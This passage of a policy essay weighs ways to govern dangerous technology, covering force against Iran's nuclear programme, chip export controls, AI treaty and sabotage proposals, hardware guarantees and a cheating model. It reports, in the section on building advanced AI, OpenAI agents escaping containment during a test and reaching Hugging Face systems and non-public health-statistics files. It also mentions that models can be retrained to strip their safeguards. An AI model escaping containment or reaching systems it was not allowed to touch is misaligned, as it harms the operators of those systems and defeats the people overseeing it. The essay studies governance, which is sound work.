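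The strikes therefore destroyed large, visible plants but left a small, movable stock of uranium that nobody could check. They may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, but a hidden plant could make the delay much shorter. Grossi said in October 2025 that military action might have short-term effects but only diplomacy could provide a lasting solution, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear chief says military action cannot destroy Iran nuclear program* (2025). He has an institutional interest in a diplomatic agreement, since his agency's inspectors would return under it, but the missing uranium is evidence for his view.

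Force would be even less suitable against a dangerous pathogen. A laboratory can be small enough to look like any other building, and bombing it might release the organism the attackers wanted to contain. If a single release could kill billions, even a successful raid would be extremely risky.

### One dominant superpower

Bostrom notes, without recommending it, that in theory one superpower would be enough if it could impose controls on everyone else in an emergency. It would not need a vote or a treaty, so it could act within days.

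The United States came closest to such a position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building one. More recently, after two wars, it still has not located all the uranium in Iran, which has little more than 1 per cent of the world's population. Policing every laboratory and home in an unwilling country would be much harder than finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium, and would probably require an occupation or a new local government. Military planners often assume that an occupying force needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying Iran, with its 90 million people, would take 1.8 million soldiers, more than the entire active-duty American military.

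A superpower would need far more control than any state has now, and might need new technology to get it. It would then have most of the powers of a global authority, including those that make a lasting tyranny possible, but the people it ruled abroad would have no vote. No one could force the superpower to control its own laboratories. The FBI concluded, for example, that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an American army laboratory.

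### An alternative to global governance?

Supplier groups, trade clubs and interdiction are alternatives to a global authority because they have no common body that can give orders to every state. They are still global governance in the broad sense, because governments coordinate to restrain others across borders. To be effective, they would have to work reliably on every state that mattered, but Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built their first bombs after the nuclear suppliers began meeting. That record may be good enough if the world can survive a few more states getting the weapon, but it would be disastrous if a single failure were fatal.

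Strong states could make the system more reliable by watching more closely and using more force, but the system would then more closely resemble rule by a dominant superpower, or by a small committee of great powers acting as one. The choice would be more about who should control a global authority than about whether to have one.

Many governments already object to a few suppliers deciding what the rest may buy. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes developing countries' complaint that export controls infringe their right to peaceful technology. The NPT calls this right "inalienable" and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The United States replies that the right is conditional and that suppliers may judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. China, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group,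 has sponsored UN resolutions on the issue, which the General Assembly adopted with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

The suppliers' conduct has strengthened the complaint. In 2008, after the United States pressed for an exception, they agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which had tested bombs and never joined the treaty. They may have had good strategic reasons, but Iran could point out that India got better terms by staying outside the treaty. Such complaints can weaken enforcement, because strong states need others to search ships and prosecute smugglers, and a government that regards the controls as a cartel may do as little as it can.

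Using force also risks a wider war. The campaign against Iran was meant to prevent a nuclear danger, but in May 2026 it came close to causing a different one when Iranian drones struck a working nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates. Grossi warned the Security Council how serious the consequences could have been, according to the United Nations' *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*. In July, Iran attacked American bases across the Middle East, killing three Americans in Jordan. By September, after six months of intermittent fighting, Iran was more confident that it could keep going, according to American intelligence assessments in Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. American analysts also thought that continued strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating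 Position* (2026).

Attacks and threats can also give a government a stronger reason to arm. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government said publicly that disarming had made him vulnerable. In November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, said officials must now consider withdrawing from the NPT and strengthening deterrence. The assembly cited threats against the country's nuclear capabilities, according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. Iran has not left the treaty, and Kommersant reports that Russia does not want it to.

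This incentive would be weaker for a technology that no government could safely use. A mirror bacterium would endanger its owner as much as anyone else, so a government under threat might prefer almost any other deterrent. But a ruler who expected to lose power anyway might still threaten to release one, and other states would struggle to tell whether he was bluffing.

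## Advanced AI as a test of the claim

Whether one uncontrolled country could undo everyone else's rules on AI depends on what the rules cover. Building one of the most capable systems takes a large and visible computing facility, but copying an existing system may take only an internet connection.

In June 2026, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Some other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model. Nobody can switch off a model after other people have downloaded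 its weights.

### Building and copying

Companies train the leading models on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph these data centres. The chips are very hard to make, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the best ones. A government that controls part of the supply chain can therefore restrict the building of these data centres even in countries that have not agreed to any limits.

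The United States does this to China, and Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips have turned to renting them in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, though it exempted American companies, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Even without those countries' consent, the rule may stop Chinese companies from renting the chips there, but only while China needs American chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of the second-tier chips it may still buy because it was trying to make its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he thought it was probably many years behind.

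Building a given system also gets easier over time. In 2024 researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 of the same chips in four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building.

Copying a model is already much easier. A model with a trillion weights fits on a portable disk, a handful of good chips can run it, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Aarne and Petrie note that someone who wants to break rules on training has to compromise a great many chips, whereas someone who wants to steal a powerful model may need to compromise only one.

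Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag holds and American companies reach a dangerous capability in January but keep it to themselves, anybody can download a rough equivalent in May. Control by a few states would then last about four months, while the weapons treaties took five to 17 years to come into force.

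The figure is an average over general tests, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or much longer. The lag also depends on policy. It is short because some companies, many of them Chinese, choose to publish their models. If their governments forbade this, the lag would last until the next developer willing to publish caught up, which could take years. But if even one government with a capable developer refused to forbid publication, everyone else's restrictions on that level of capability would fail.

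So the argument about a single state applies to published models, but only a handful of countries have developers near the frontier. Luxembourg can't undo the rules by itself unless somebody builds a leading model there or moves one there to publish it. Getting a few countries to cooperate is much easier than getting 193 governments to control every biology laboratory. In the experiments on weakest-link games, pairs of players usually cooperated where groups of 15 failed.

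It is unclear how much damage a published model would let a small group do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models did not significantly help novices, but those models dated from mid-2025. If published models remain fairly harmless when small groups use them, governments can tolerate the copying of models and need to agree only about building them.

Building advanced AI carries its own risks to other countries. In July 2026, during a test, agents made by the American company OpenAI escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent also got into non-public files on a website for Australian health statistics, though a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. In these cases, the controls failed in the leading AI power, the country that others are least able to compel, rather than in the kind of failed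 state or rogue regime that the argument about uncontrolled countries usually brings to mind.

### A ban on larger models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants governments to stop the race altogether. It expects superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

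The draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a leading chip from the same period, would have to keep it in a registered facility open to monitoring. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, because it could let someone train a dangerous model below the limit.

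Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would take 18 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find facilities far smaller than the data centres that satellites can easily spot. But their job would be simpler in that any large training run they found would be a violation, as an unauthorized uranium mine would have been under the atomic plan of 1946.

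The United States and China would have to lead the coalition, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would have to join early. A country that refused to join would lose its supply of chips and face sanctions. If it kept building advanced AI, members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. The agreement would therefore be a treaty among its members but act more like a global authority over countries that don't sign. It offers no better way than earlier schemes to deal with a holdout that has nuclear weapons.

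The officials who decided which research was too dangerous would have power over much of computer science. The two leading states could also easily hold back everyone else while quietly exempting their own military laboratories. The ban would not remove the models people have already downloaded.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also made a case for prohibition in 2026. *A Narrow Path* (2024), an earlier plan he wrote with colleagues, proposed forbidding superintelligence for 20 years while governments built institutions that could handle it. A time limit makes a ban easier to accept, but the computing power needed to build superintelligence could fall a lot in 20 years, so the ban would be hardest to enforce near its end.

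### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs a research centre on AI safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. No great power, they say, would let another build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that failed, bomb its data centres or power stations. Each side would know this and hold back. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

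No state has to join such an arrangement, and a state that ignores the warnings is sabotaged. However, any strong state can use the supposed threat as a pretext to wreck a competitor's ordinary data centres. A state could also make an honest mistake about a rival, because it is easy to count the rival's chips from outside but hard to judge its progress in software.

The attacks on Iran suggest another weakness, since they left its stock of enriched uranium unaccounted for. Model weights are even easier to hide, because they are computer files and their owners can keep copies in several cities. Bombing a data centre would delay further training, perhaps for years, but the attacker could not be sure that it had destroyed every copy of the model.

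Threats of this kind don't deter people who want to cause a catastrophe, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, and companies would protect their model weights from theft. Unlike deterrence, non-proliferation needs nearly every capable developer to take part, because of the four-month lag. China and the United States could each deter the other from building superintelligence and still fail to stop terrorists from using a model published by a company in a third country.

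### Guarantees built into chips

Under either a ban or a milder agreement, rivals would need a way to check on each other without giving away secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building these checks into the hardware. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, a "guarantee processor", through which all data would have to pass. The processor could, for example, sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

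In one version, the chips only provide evidence, and governments that detect a violation respond in the usual ways. In a stricter version, the chips enforce rules directly, such as by blocking large training runs unless the model passes safety tests. All or most member governments would have to sign any change to these rules, so no single government could suddenly exempt its own chips. Direct enforcement would also work on terrorists who don't care about punishment.

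The states that produce advanced chips would have to join. Other countries would then receive chips with the rules built in, whether or not they agreed to the rules. A country that wanted to avoid them would have to make its own chips or collect old ones. This would come close to giving a global authority power over large-scale AI, and the authority would not need an army.

The scheme would be much weaker against small operations. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors test one device in every thousand that leaves the factory. If a spy agency has altered 1,000 of the devices, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if it has altered only ten, their chance is 1 per cent. Ten chips are far too few to train a leading AI model, but they might be enough to remove the safeguards from a stolen model.

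Aarne and Petrie also warn about abuse. If each chip needed a licence regularly renewed by the local government, that government would gain substantial power over individual users. If any two of three great powers could approve the updates that keep the world's chips running, those two could threaten to withhold approval until the third met their demands. Worse, one state might secretly find a way around the rules and then refuse to approve the fix, which would leave it as the only state free to build what it liked. They suggest that every chip should always allow small computations, under a baseline they compare to a bill of rights, but they say this would be very hard to implement in early versions.

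They also mention a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware, and see it as a less violent version of deterrence by sabotage. It would put far fewer lives at risk than bombing, but a country whose hospitals and banks depended on AI would still give its rival a powerful weapon.

### When two rivals would keep an agreement

Even if rivals could detect cheating, one might still decide it was worth it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to find out when. In it, two states have agreed to restrain AI development, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once the other side discovers a violation, both race without restraint until one dominates or a catastrophe ruins both.

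Let the agreement be worth 1 to each side, and let winning the race be worth *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it doesn't, then cheating is worth on average

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Neither side gains by cheating as long as this is less than 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the status quo and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Aarne and Petrie write that these values could keep both sides in the agreement even if the first to cheat had a 75 per cent chance of winning. But 1.5 × 0.90 × 0.75 is about 1.01, so cheating has a slightly higher expected value than the status quo. Their appendix gives the correct limit, 74 per cent. With a 75 per cent chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe would have to be a little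 over 11 per cent for the agreement to hold.

The appendix also makes a more serious error. It states that the agreement is stable if *p* is greater than 1/*W*, however likely the cheat is to win, but the formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. When winning is worth 1.5, the required chance of catastrophe is therefore 33 per cent, not 67 per cent, so agreement is easier than the appendix implies. When winning is worth 3, the required chance is 67 per cent, not 33 per cent, so agreement is harder.

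The table shows how likely the first to cheat can be to win before cheating pays.

| Value of winning | 2 per cent chance of catastrophe | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 85 per cent | 93 per cent | Cheating never pays |
| 1.5 | 68 per cent | 74 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 51 per cent | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 3 | 34 per cent | 37 per cent | 48 per cent |

In the bottom row, even a race from an equal start is more attractive than the agreement. This result depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between governments that mainly want to keep what they have and governments that value extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount. For the second group, they think the figure would be between 2 and 10.

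Losing to a rival is also probably not as bad as a catastrophe, as they acknowledge. A government might well prefer a world dominated by its rival to a world in ruins. If losing were worth half as much as the status quo, the limit in the main example would fall from 74 to 61 per cent, because cheating would be less risky.

The model's test is whether a state would cheat if it were sure that the other was honest, but real governments are never sure. Suppose the first state to cheat has a 70 per cent chance of winning, which is low enough for the agreement to pass the test, and that two states that cheat at the same moment have equal chances. If its rival cheats, a state gets 0.41 by keeping its word and 0.68 by cheating too. It therefore does better to cheat whenever it thinks there is more than a 17 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If inspectors find violations faster and the first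 cheat's chance of winning falls to 60 per cent, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. Faster detection thus has a large benefit even when the agreement already passes the test.

A leading state has less reason to sign because it expects that it will probably win the race. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who thinks this way and puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent may see little benefit in an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

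### More than two parties

Adding parties can make an agreement more or less stable. Suppose the state that cheats first is three times as likely to win as any one of its otherwise equal rivals. Its chance of winning is 75 per cent against one rival and three in seven, or 43 per cent, against four. If winning is still worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating against four rivals is worth only 0.58.

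But defeating four rivals may be worth more than defeating one. If each of the five states has a fifth of the world's resources and values resources in proportion to their amount, winning everything is worth 5. Cheating is then worth 1.93, nearly twice as much as the agreement.

Each new member is also another government that might miscalculate or be replaced. In the model, any violation ends the agreement, so a minor member could set off a race between the great powers. But the members of a real AI agreement could punish a minor member for cheating and continue the agreement, as the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their promises to one another after North Korea left. The two-state calculation is therefore most useful for Washington and Beijing, because the agreement could not survive cheating by either.

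It also leaves out the apocalyptic residual, whose members are not trying to win anything. Even if both great powers had every reason to keep an agreement, small groups could still have all the models that companies had published before it took effect.

### Light rules and better defences

Governments could instead leave development mostly to companies and use the time before powerful models spread to prepare for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already give advanced cyber capabilities first to selected users, whose identities they check and whose access they can revoke. Biometric Update also describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University that would not require developers to get a licence. A developer would tell a regulator in confidence about a model with serious cyber capabilities, and the two would agree on precautions and on who should get access.

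Companies could use the four-month lag to find and repair flaws in their software with a closed model before open models catch up. Four months may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but it is probably too short for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in ten years, and it is far too short for building vaccine factories.

No state has to join, and a state that stays out cannot veto another country's defences. The danger of abuse lies with the companies, which decide who counts as a trusted user. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at a summit in Barbados that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

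In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare light regulation, a race led by the American government, a world in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI development, and an international halt. They conclude that every course except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Under light regulation, competing companies might lose control of a system they had built too hastily, and malicious people might obtain dangerous capabilities before defences were ready. Better defences do little about the first danger, because an AI that outperformed its makers at everything might get around those too. Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped to write its draft treaty, so their preference for a halt isn't surprising. People who think superintelligence is far off, or easier to control than Barnett and Scher expect,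 have much less reason to reject light regulation.

### Governments at the end of 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent experts examine them. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The statement is not binding and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign it, and Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when it appeared (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards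 as UN week opens*, 2026).

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country signed because the risks cross borders, so safeguards require international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. His reason matches the first premise of the argument for compulsion. But the companies that build the leading models are mostly American or Chinese, and the signatories can't order another government to restrain those companies.

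Countries could restrict access to their markets instead. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, also wants countries to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, this would put pressure on outsiders without their governments' consent. It would have much less effect on a developer that gives its model away.

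At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but within days he agreed to a dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements were almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump and President Xi agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in any major military action that uses AI.

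An incident channel is useful because it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. But neither government has promised to limit what its companies build, and the announcements include no inspections. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments, but so far the two countries have made hardly any commitments to verify.

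In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. He did not say where the first limit should be (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Any such limit would have to include the Chinese companies too, or only the American ones would be holding back.

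More governments have since called for an international agreement. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Charter" on keeping AI under human control, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The plan includes independent testing and reports of incidents but would not stop development. The next day several European ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on 15 December, ahead of a larger one in May 2027.

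These efforts mostly concern how companies build and test new models. The September statement does not mention publishing model weights, and Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the building of new systems, they would still have to decide which of those systems companies could release openly.
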